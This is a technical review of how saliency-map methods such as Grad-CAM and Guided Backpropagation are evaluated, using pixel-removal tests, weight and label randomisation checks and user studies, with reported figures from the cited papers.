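Ordinary training sets do not contain half-blackened photographs, so a classifier may respond to them unpredictably. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) ran Deletion and Insertion on 100 bird pictures. They compared the altered pictures with 500 unaltered ones using UMAP, which plots a network's internal representations as points on a plane. With 40% of a picture masked, its point was already far from those of the unaltered pictures. The points for blurred pictures were also separate from these, but not as far away.

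An experiment in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) gives a clearer idea of how much this affects the scores. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on pictures altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held most of the information needed to name the class, so the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

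A Deletion score therefore needs to be compared with the score for a random pixel ranking, which some maps do not beat. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested heat maps for classifiers of semiconductor wafer defects. On a DenseNet121, the heat maps scored 0.544 on Deletion, worse than the 0.508 for random pixels. On a small vision transformer, they scored 0.221, much better than the 0.480 for random pixels, so the test can also give a clear positive result.

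Another remedy is to fill the removed patches more realistically. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does this with an image generator, which widened the gap between reasonable methods and random removal. On a vision transformer, the results agreed with those from blurred and mean-colour fills, which suggests that transformers handle altered pictures better than convolutional networks do. But if the generator redraws the object that was removed, the test can't measure the effect of removing it.

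Gomez and colleagues raise a second problem, which no choice of fill can solve. Deletion and Insertion use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, not their values. If one map gives four regions the values 10, 9, 8 and 1, and another gives the same regions 10, 3, 2 and 1, both maps get the same scores, although a person would see a broad patch in the first and a single spot in the second, and draw different conclusions.

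Gomez and colleagues tested the map values themselves by measuring the correlation between each region's value and the change in class score when that region was masked or restored. For Grad-CAM on the bird pictures, the correlation was 0.35 for masking and −0.12 for restoring, so the brightness of a map was only a rough guide to how much a region mattered. In their results, Deletion and Insertion also ranked fairly similar methods differently, with Grad-CAM++ first of six on Deletion and fourth on Insertion.

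The tester also has to choose how to order some pixels. Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets many cells to zero, and the program has to put those tied pixels in some order. Guided Backpropagation gives some pixels negative values, which the tester can rank last or by absolute value.

### Retraining the classifier

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar pictures by training new networks on them. In their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), they made a saliency map for every training and test picture, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels were not essential for recognising the class. They repeated this for several fractions of pixels, training five networks for each.

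These are the accuracies on ImageNet, where lower is better. The last column averages the squared guided maps of 15 noisy copies of the picture:

| Pixels removed | Random order | Sobel edge filter | Guided Backpropagation | Guided maps, squared and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65% | 72.89% | 72.29% | 69.74% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 71.61% | 71.18% | 52.21% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 65.94% | 70.38% | 15.53% |

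Removing the 90% of pixels that Guided Backpropagation ranked highest lowered the model's accuracy less than removing 90% at random. The ordinary gradient and Integrated Gradients also did worse than random. Negative values were part of the problem. Squaring a guided map, which ranks pixels by size regardless of sign, improved its result by about 8 points at 90% removal and made it slightly better than random. Combining squaring with averaging produced a much larger gain, which Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain.

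They did not test Grad-CAM, but others have, using CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), Grad-CAM was among the clear leaders. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels Guided Backpropagation chose did not lower accuracy until 70% of the image's pixels were gone, whereas the pixels Grad-CAM chose proved important. That paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps closed the gap. ROAR may therefore reward smoothness itself, which could explain some of Grad-CAM's lead over Guided Backpropagation.

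ROAR also has a more basic limitation, which is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original classifier relied on the left-hand cat in a picture of two cats. A perfect map marks that cat, the test removes it, and the new network learns to recognise the other one. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant information, and they remove many different fractions of the pixels to find the point at which the last copy disappears. They argue that a large drop in accuracy is still good evidence for a map. That seems right, but a small drop is harder to interpret, because either a poor map or redundant information could cause it.

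### Clues in the shape of the gaps

A network retrained on images with missing pixels can learn from the positions of the gaps. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted this extra clue, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured its strength in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). They give the example of a network trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map marks the object, so the test blanks out the side the object is on, and the retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the blank.

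The pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal a picture's class. In one test, a network was trained on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which show where pixels would be missing and contain none of the picture. The masks were based on maps from Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and variants of both. With the most revealing masks, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for full pictures.

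This casts doubt on ROAR's conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. Guided maps follow edges, so replacing their top pixels with one colour may trace the object's outline, which a new network could learn to recognise. Random gaps don't give this clue, so the comparison with random removal is unfair to any map that has a recognisable shape. However, the leak can't fully explain the result, because the squared and averaged guided maps also have a structure, and removing their top pixels still reduced accuracy to 15.53%.

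Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (for "remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to see. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 100 and the diagonal ones 40, the new pixel gets 400/6 + 160/12, or 80. Where neighbours are missing too, the program solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averaging.

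With this fill, the rankings of eight methods became much more consistent. The figures are rank correlations:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest first and lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest first and lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

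ROAD omits retraining because it no longer changed the ranking much. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to about 33 seconds. Guided Backpropagation still did badly in both removal orders, so the constant fill was not the only cause of its poor results in ROAR.

Rong and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but the way ROAD fills in removed pixels would probably favour it. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight thin lines, and when these are removed, averaging the original pixels on both sides can restore much of what was there. Grad-CAM highlights large blobs, whose middles have no original pixels nearby to average, so their content is lost. Removing the same number of pixels for each method would therefore hide more of the picture for Grad-CAM.

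### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues used a different removal test in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. They made an occlusion map of each picture by covering one patch at a time, and computed its rank correlation with each saliency map, averaged over 2,510 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion map |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
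| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods, but these numbers give only weak support for such a broad claim. If the values were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.254 would mean that Grad-CAM and the occlusion map put roughly 59% of pairs of locations in the same order, compared with 56% for Guided Backpropagation and 50% by chance. With so many pictures, the gap between the two methods is probably real, although the paper gives no measure of spread. The gap of 0.007 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM may be due to chance.

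The low values therefore support only the claim that Grad-CAM agrees slightly better on average with this kind of occlusion map. They do not show that either method is faithful in absolute terms, or which one to trust for a particular picture. They also do not show that the saliency maps are bad, because the occlusion map is an imperfect reference. For example, covering one of two cats may barely change the score even if the classifier uses both.

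The occlusion map also depends on the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels and considered 35 by 35 a good compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance. A patch of that size is wider than two cells of Grad-CAM's grid on VGG-16, so the occlusion map is a fairly coarse reference, which should favor Grad-CAM over a method that shows fine details such as whiskers.

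### Whether the scores are reliable

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, used methods from psychological testing to check whether a score ranks saliency methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and measured agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any removal score was 0.48, and none exceeded 0.28 when random colours replaced the removed pixels. A method that scores best on average may therefore be the wrong choice for a single picture, such as one patient's X-ray.

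The order of removal mattered even more than the fill. With a mean-colour fill, Gradient×Input scored best when the test removed the highest-ranked pixels first, but worst when it removed the lowest-ranked first. The edge detector was among the best in the second test, although it ignores the network. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector ranks flat areas of colour lowest, and replacing those with the mean colour removes little that helps identify the object. Guided Backpropagation, which they did not test, might benefit in the same way.

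This is consistent with the finding that coarse maps do well on Insertion, which is nearly equivalent to removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. Tomsett and colleagues stopped after removing 100 of 1,024 pixels, when nearly all of the edges were still in place. Insertion also covers the stage when only a few top-ranked pixels are visible, where a connected region has the advantage.

Stassin and colleagues tested the reliability of faithfulness scores by including three fake saliency methods: random values, an edge filter and a central blob. A faithfulness score should rank all three near the bottom. None of the removal-based scores did so consistently across the networks and datasets tested, and with ResNet-50, Deletion gave the random map a good rank. Hooker and colleagues' experiment suggests that this happens because random gaps strongly disrupt the predictions of a network that wasn't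 trained on images with such gaps.

Tomsett and colleagues regard such conflicts as a sign that the scores are untrustworthy. In November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues argued instead that many conflicts arise because the scores test different claims, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. They proved that a third criterion, infidelity, can reverse the ranking given by either of these. Infidelity measures the error when a map's values are used to predict how much a change in the input will change the output.

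Their argument works well for the order of removal, because finding the important pixels and finding the unimportant ones are different tasks. It works less well for the choice of what replaces the removed pixels. On this view, someone who paints pixels black should be able to say why black is the right comparison, but Tomsett and colleagues found that most papers give no reason. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, treat removal scores as one kind of evidence among several.

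The scores have nevertheless become training targets. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce maps that maximise the area under the Insertion curve. As their title suggests, this makes sense if the area measures faithfulness. If it also rewards a particular fill or a smooth map, training will build those biases into the maps too. Møller and colleagues therefore report other measures as well, including one that randomises the model's weights.

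*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that Deletion and Insertion do not test whether a map distinguishes one class from a similar one. This matters for Guided Backpropagation even if the removal scores are reliable. In a photograph with a single dog, the same Guided Backpropagation map could score well as an explanation of both "boxer" and "bulldog", because removing the dog lowers both probabilities.

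## Tests that randomise the model

Unlike a pixel-removal test, a randomisation test keeps the picture and changes the classifier. It replaces what the classifier has learned with something random and checks whether the saliency map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, proposed two such tests. One randomises the network's weights, and the other randomises the labels it is trained on. Neither needs annotated boxes or study participants.

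### Random weights and random labels

The weight test starts with a trained network and a saliency map for one image. The tester replaces the weights of the top layer, which computes the class scores, with random numbers and makes the map again. The tester repeats this for each layer below, moving down until the whole network is random. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers each kind of map depends on.

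The label test compared the maps of two networks. One was trained on the correct labels, and the other was trained on shuffled labels until it got more than 95% of them right. The second network had memorised its training pictures and could only guess at new ones. If shuffling the diagnoses on a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, those maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

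Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. One of the measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues computed it with and without the values' signs, and the two versions can disagree:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from trained network | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Map from randomised network | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

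The maps' correlation is 0.2 with signs and 1 without them, because the maps are identical once the signs are removed. Integrated Gradients showed a similar gap on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the unsigned one stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird in the picture. Integrated Gradients multiplies its averaged gradients by the picture's pixel values, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

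Another measure was the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares the maps window by window. For windows A and B, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The last measure was the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

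### Grad-CAM passes and Guided Backpropagation fails

Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages, and ran both the weight test and the label test on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They count the ordinary gradient and Grad-CAM as passing, since both changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the weight test, their maps showed no change on any network or dataset, however many layers were random. In the label test, their maps changed visibly but still gave positive values to most of the digit.

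Adebayo and colleagues made a guided map of a skeletal X-ray for a network trained to estimate a child's age, and another for the same network with all its weights randomised. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have told from them whether the network had learned anything.

Most of these results are plotted as curves without published numbers, and one of the curves is hard to reconcile with Grad-CAM passing. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM was among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. Its pass must therefore rest on the other measures and on how the maps looked. The formula may explain the high SSIM. Both fractions equal 1 when a window is blank in both maps, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU can leave large parts of a map blank. Two maps with blobs in different places could therefore still get a high average.

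### Why the edges survive

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so it would fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency methods with an edge detector, and the pictures from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the detector's output.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a tiny network to explain how edges can appear without training. The network slides one 3×3 filter over a greyscale image, applies ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to whichever of the nine nearby units are on, meaning their output is positive. In a flat area, all nine units receive the same input, so they are either all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some units are on and others off, so the sum is different and the edge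 stands out even though the filter is random.

This also explains edges in the ordinary gradient, but only for a single layer. In a deeper network with random weights, the ordinary gradient is noise, but the Guided Backpropagation map still shows the input image, as the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts.

The theory also depends on filters being small. The number of random filters needed to recover a patch grows with the number of values in the patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit takes the whole picture as input instead of a small patch. When Nie and colleagues tried such a layer with 70,000 random units on a picture 64 pixels wide, the guided map was still worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. The edges therefore come partly from the design of convolutional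 networks, which randomising the weights does not change.

Nie and colleagues also showed which trained layers matter, by mixing trained and random layers in VGG-16. When they trained only the lower layers, the guided map lost more of the background with each additional trained convolutional layer. Once all the blocks of convolutional layers had trained weights, it made almost no difference whether the fully connected layers above them were trained or random. They then randomised single layers of the trained network:

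| Randomised layer | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | blurry |
| A layer in the third block | clean, with much of the background |
| A layer in the fifth block | clean, without the background |

The Guided Backpropagation map therefore depends on some of the weights, so "no change" is too strong for VGG-16. A fully random VGG-16 reproduced every detail of the photograph, whereas the trained one produced a line drawing. But the weights that matter are mostly in the early layers, which determine what kinds of patch get through. The layers that use these patches to distinguish between classes have hardly any effect on the map.

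### Tasks that can hide a difference

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) accept that a map should depend on the model, but object to the pictures used to test this. A map for a trained network should mark a handwritten digit, but a map for a random network may reasonably mark it too, because the picture contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method were perfect. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single object near the centre.

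They describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained network learns, and also which pictures the tester uses, and both affect the map. Their remedy is to compare the trained and random networks separately for each task, and then average the differences:

effect(x) = Σ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x), summed over all tasks t

Here S(x; M) is the map of picture x for network M, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of task t given picture x. The difference may be close to zero if digit recognition is the only task, but adding a second task that needs only part of the same picture can reveal a difference.

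For one such task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures they had altered. On a complete digit, the trained network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from the random network's. For another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name what they had added, if anything. Both networks were 99% accurate. The ordinary gradient and Guided Backpropagation each highlighted whichever object the network had to name.

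They also paired small ImageNet pictures, one from each of two groups of five classes, such as an espresso beside a baboon. The label was always the class of the picture from the first group, here the espresso. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate, and both methods marked only the espresso. When the network had random weights or only ordinary ImageNet training, both methods marked both pictures.

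These results show that guided maps can reflect training, but the evidence consists of example maps, and Grad-CAM was not tested. They also seem to conflict with the results of the grid pointing game, in which guided maps were poor at finding the right tile. A likely explanation is that the espresso network never had to recognise baboons, so its convolutional layers could learn to filter them out. An ordinary classifier has to recognise every class in the grid, so its early layers must let all of them through. If this explanation is right, a guided map can show what a network has learned to ignore altogether, but not why it chose one class over another.

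The outcome also depends on the type of model. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, found that Integrated Gradients maps kept the structure of the picture when they randomised an Inception network, but changed readily when they randomised BERT, a language model. Leaving out the multiplication by the input roughly halved their SSIM on pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the tests to object detectors and reported that maps for one of them, EfficientDet-D0, passed.

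### Noise and strong activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by the similarity scores. They first found that, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Guided Backpropagation did worse than the ordinary gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients in the weight test. But it did much better than all three when they replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each picture with blurred copies.

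One cause is that noise lowers SSIM. Suppose two windows each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5. Ignoring the constants, the second fraction in the formula is 0.5. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to both windows leaves the covariance at 0.5 but raises each variance to 2, so the fraction falls to 0.25. The noisier method looks twice as sensitive to the weights, although the noise has nothing to do with them. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which gives the ordinary gradient an advantage over the cleaner guided maps.

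Randomising from the top also changes the network less than one might expect. The layers below are still trained, and if they do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so an accurate map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. A theorem in the same paper covers two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other, with random weights into the next layer. If the more active group's total contribution is positive, the less active group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

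Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, because much of the signal had bypassed that layer. The saliency map hardly changed, which was correct given how much of the signal was unaffected. A method whose map changed more would have scored better on the test despite being less faithful to the network.

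This argument is a strong reason not to rank methods by SSIM, but a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation. Randomising everything above the convolutional layers leaves the network unable to classify images, yet a guided map still looks almost the same. The contrary evidence from blurring patches has the usual weaknesses of a pixel-removal test, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using randomisation only as a binary test of whether the weights have any effect on the map.

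### Two revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the weight test in two ways. The first, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 noisy copies of each picture before making the comparison. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers cannot pass on their patterns. Smoothing made the ordinary gradient look less sensitive and barely affected Guided Backpropagation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains only a small part of it.

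The second, Efficient MPRT, does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

If a map's values are spread equally over two bins before randomisation and four bins after it, the entropy doubles from ln 2 to ln 4 and the score is 1. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the ordinary gradient and SmoothGrad on this score, the reverse of the original result. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a map of random values.

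We should treat that ranking with caution because entropy ignores position. If randomising the network moved Grad-CAM's blob from a bird to the sky without changing its shape, the map's values would fall into the same bins and the score would be 0, even though the map now highlighted a different part of the image.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test was. A reliable test should give similar results after a slight disturbance of the pictures or the network, and different results after a severe one. For a group of four methods that included Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, on VGG-16, the original test scored 0.637 out of 1, the smoothed version 0.688 and the entropy version 0.630. The standard deviations were 0.04 to 0.05, so these differences are not convincing. All the methods changed to some degree after randomisation, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that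 all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, pass a simple yes-or-no test, which requires only some change.

### Localisation and randomisation on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on localisation and weight randomisation. They used two collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and one with boxes around signs of pneumonia. They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is close to the pixel average precision that Choe and colleagues use. To pass, a map had to score higher than a fixed map that ignores the X-ray and simply averages all the reference regions in the training and validation images.

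The weight test randomised all the weights in Inception v3 and computed the SSIM between each method's maps before and after. A method passed if this SSIM was lower than the average for 50 random pairs of its maps of different X-rays, all made with the trained network. The last column below shows whether each method located pneumonia significantly better with trained weights than with random ones.

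| Method | Localisation, both collections | Randomisation, pneumothorax | Randomisation, pneumonia | Training improved localisation of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | fail | pass | pass | no |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass | yes |
| Ordinary gradient | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| SmoothGrad | fail | fail | pass | no |
| Integrated Gradients | fail | fail | fail | no |
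| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | fail | fail | pass | no |
| XRAI | pass | fail | fail | yes |

The localisation and randomisation tests gave the same verdict in only 5 of the 16 comparisons, and in all five the method failed both. XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the picture, was the only method to pass on localisation, and it failed both randomisation tests. It still localised abnormalities less well than networks trained to mark them, scoring 0.224 against 0.404 on pneumothorax and 0.519 against 0.596 on pneumonia.

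Guided Backpropagation passed here but failed in the original study, although Adebayo is an author of both and both used Inception v3. A likely reason is the pass mark. Chest X-rays look much alike, so guided maps of two different patients may be similar too. If their average SSIM were 0.6, a drop to 0.5 after randomisation would pass. Two noisy gradient maps may have an SSIM of only 0.1, and the gradient method would then have to score below 0.1 to pass. A relative pass mark can therefore make the test harder for noisy methods, which have an advantage when raw SSIM is compared.

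The last column is more informative about these maps than the pass mark, because SSIM measures only how much a map changes, not whether it changes for the better. Guided Backpropagation changed enough to pass, but it located pneumonia no better with trained weights than with random ones. XRAI changed too little to pass, but training did improve its localisation, so it must depend on the weights.

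### What a pass or a failure shows

A method can pass this test without explaining anything. A program could use a network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and display the noise as a saliency map. The map would change completely whenever the weights did, so it would pass with an excellent score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. When Grad-CAM and the ordinary gradient both pass, the size of the change in their maps is no reason to prefer either.

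Failing a randomisation test can rule a method out for a particular purpose, such as finding errors in a model. If a programming error swapped the final-layer weights for "cat" and "dog", the new Grad-CAM map for "cat" would be the old map for "dog". In a photograph of both animals, the highlighted region would move from one to the other and reveal the error. The Guided Backpropagation maps would also be swapped, but they were nearly identical to begin with, so nobody could find the error by looking at them.

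The same failure matters less to someone who only wants to see which edges the early layers respond to. Adebayo and colleagues allow for such uses, and offered their tests as a guide to what a method can be used for, not as an overall judgement of it. Nie and colleagues found the same weakness in fully trained networks just by changing the class, so the case against using Guided Backpropagation to explain a choice between classes does not depend on SSIM or on the order in which the layers are randomised.

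## What people can do when shown the maps

A user study can test directly whether a saliency map helps someone notice an error such as swapped weights for "cat" and "dog". But such studies measure different things, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | What participants do | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | rank maps or choose between them | people often choose the method's maps |
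| Trust | rate how much they trust the classifier | they trust a better classifier more |
| Naming the class | say which class a map is for | the answer matches the class chosen by the tester |
| Predicting the output | say what the classifier will answer | the prediction matches the classifier's answer, right or wrong |
| Spotting errors | say whether an answer is wrong, or whether the classifier relies on a shortcut | the verdict matches a known error |
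| Deciding with help | classify the picture themselves after seeing the classifier's answer and the map | the decision matches the true label |

People's preferences and trust ratings are the easiest responses to collect. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also picked the most comprehensible of three maps. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants marked the parts of a painting they considered relevant to a label such as "Virgin Mary", then ranked maps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM. Such a ranking measures plausibility, because the participants could not know what the model had used.

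Suppose a classifier recognises ducks by the water around them. One map outlines the duck and another marks the water. People would probably prefer the outline, trust the classifier more because of it, and more easily identify "duck" as the class the map was for. But only the map of the water would help them predict that the classifier will label a lake with no ducks as "duck".

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found a real conflict between measures, although the explanations it tested were not saliency maps. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain level, and was right 75% of the time. It explained each answer with either four pictures of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients. One group of participants predicted the AI's answers, and another used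 them as advice for their own decisions.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making their own decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to decide for themselves preferred the ingredient list to the similar plates, but it made them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy would hardly have shown this, since it works out to about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the list took more effort to check, so people who were free to ignore it accepted the AI's advice. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, which they may not do in ordinary use.

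### The two studies in the Grad-CAM paper

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They made the maps with VGG-16 and the older, less accurate AlexNet.

The first study tested whether people could tell which category a map was for. The researchers chose PASCAL VOC pictures containing exactly two categories of object and made a map for each category. 43 workers chose which of the two categories each map depicted, covering 90 pairs of a picture and a category, with nine answers for each map. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with the deconvolutional network and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation.

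Guessing would give 50%, so even the best of these results is modest. Guided Backpropagation's result is what one would expect from a map that hardly changes with the class. Its score of 44% does not show that the maps misled people. Workers who judge the same map will often make the same mistake, so nine answers about one map contain less information than nine answers about different maps. If all nine workers always agreed, there would effectively be only 90 answers, and 44% would be well within the range of chance and 61% only just outside it.

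Selvaraju and colleagues also remark that Guided Backpropagation's maps look nicer than the deconvolutional network's, although people did worse with Guided Backpropagation. They did not measure which maps the workers preferred, but their remark is a reason not to choose a method by how its maps look.

The second study tested whether maps help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 had a mean average precision of 79.09 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 69.20 for AlexNet. The researchers used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not judge the networks by their predictions. For each picture, workers saw a map from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) through 0 (equal) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The 54 workers favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00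 with Guided Backpropagation.

Both kinds of map led people to favour the stronger network, and most of the effect appeared without Grad-CAM. This is compatible with Guided Backpropagation's poor results in randomisation tests, because the early layers that shape its maps differ between VGG-16 and AlexNet. The workers may also have favoured whichever network produced the tidier picture, which the study cannot rule out with only two networks. The paper gives no measure of spread, so the gap of 0.27 is hard to judge.

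Neither study showed people Grad-CAM maps alone. Both compared Guided Backpropagation with the product of the two methods, so they suggest that adding Grad-CAM to a guided map helps people. They do not show whether people would do better with Grad-CAM alone than with Guided Backpropagation. In the naming task, that would probably depend on how the map was displayed. A Grad-CAM blob on a blank background gives almost no hint of the category, but the same blob over a photograph marks one of the two objects.

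### Telling what a network relied on

An experiment with 50 online workers in the late 2010s tested whether maps show people which of two clues a network used. The researchers trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom. The caption always matched the class for one network and was random for another. Tests on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself.

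Each worker saw maps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for one network. After looking at four pictures and their maps, the worker rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network, on a ten-point scale. The workers' ratings correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

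For cabs, the network relied mainly on the picture even when the caption always matched, but workers who saw its maps rated the caption as more important. The maps in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment were misleading in a similar way. The choice of method mattered in individual cases, because whenever one method led workers to the right answer, the other did not. But neither method was reliable. The workers did not see maps from Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation.

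### Predicting the network's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether maps help people predict what a classifier will do with a new picture. They used a VGG-16 network and maps made with LRP. Most participants in a pilot study had preferred LRP's maps to LIME's because LRP's follow the contours of objects. That preference might extend to Guided Backpropagation's maps, but it is weak evidence of which maps are useful.

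The main study divided 64 participants with technical backgrounds into four groups, which saw saliency maps, the network's class scores, both, or neither. For the same 14 pictures, seven for "cat" and seven for "horse", everyone predicted whether the network would report the animal. Each picture came with 12 similar examples. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three, and reported an animal that was not there in three. The maps appeared only beside these examples, not the picture being judged, so participants had to work out a general rule. They earned £0.50 for each correct prediction on top of a fixed payment.

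| | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 60.7% | 55.1% |
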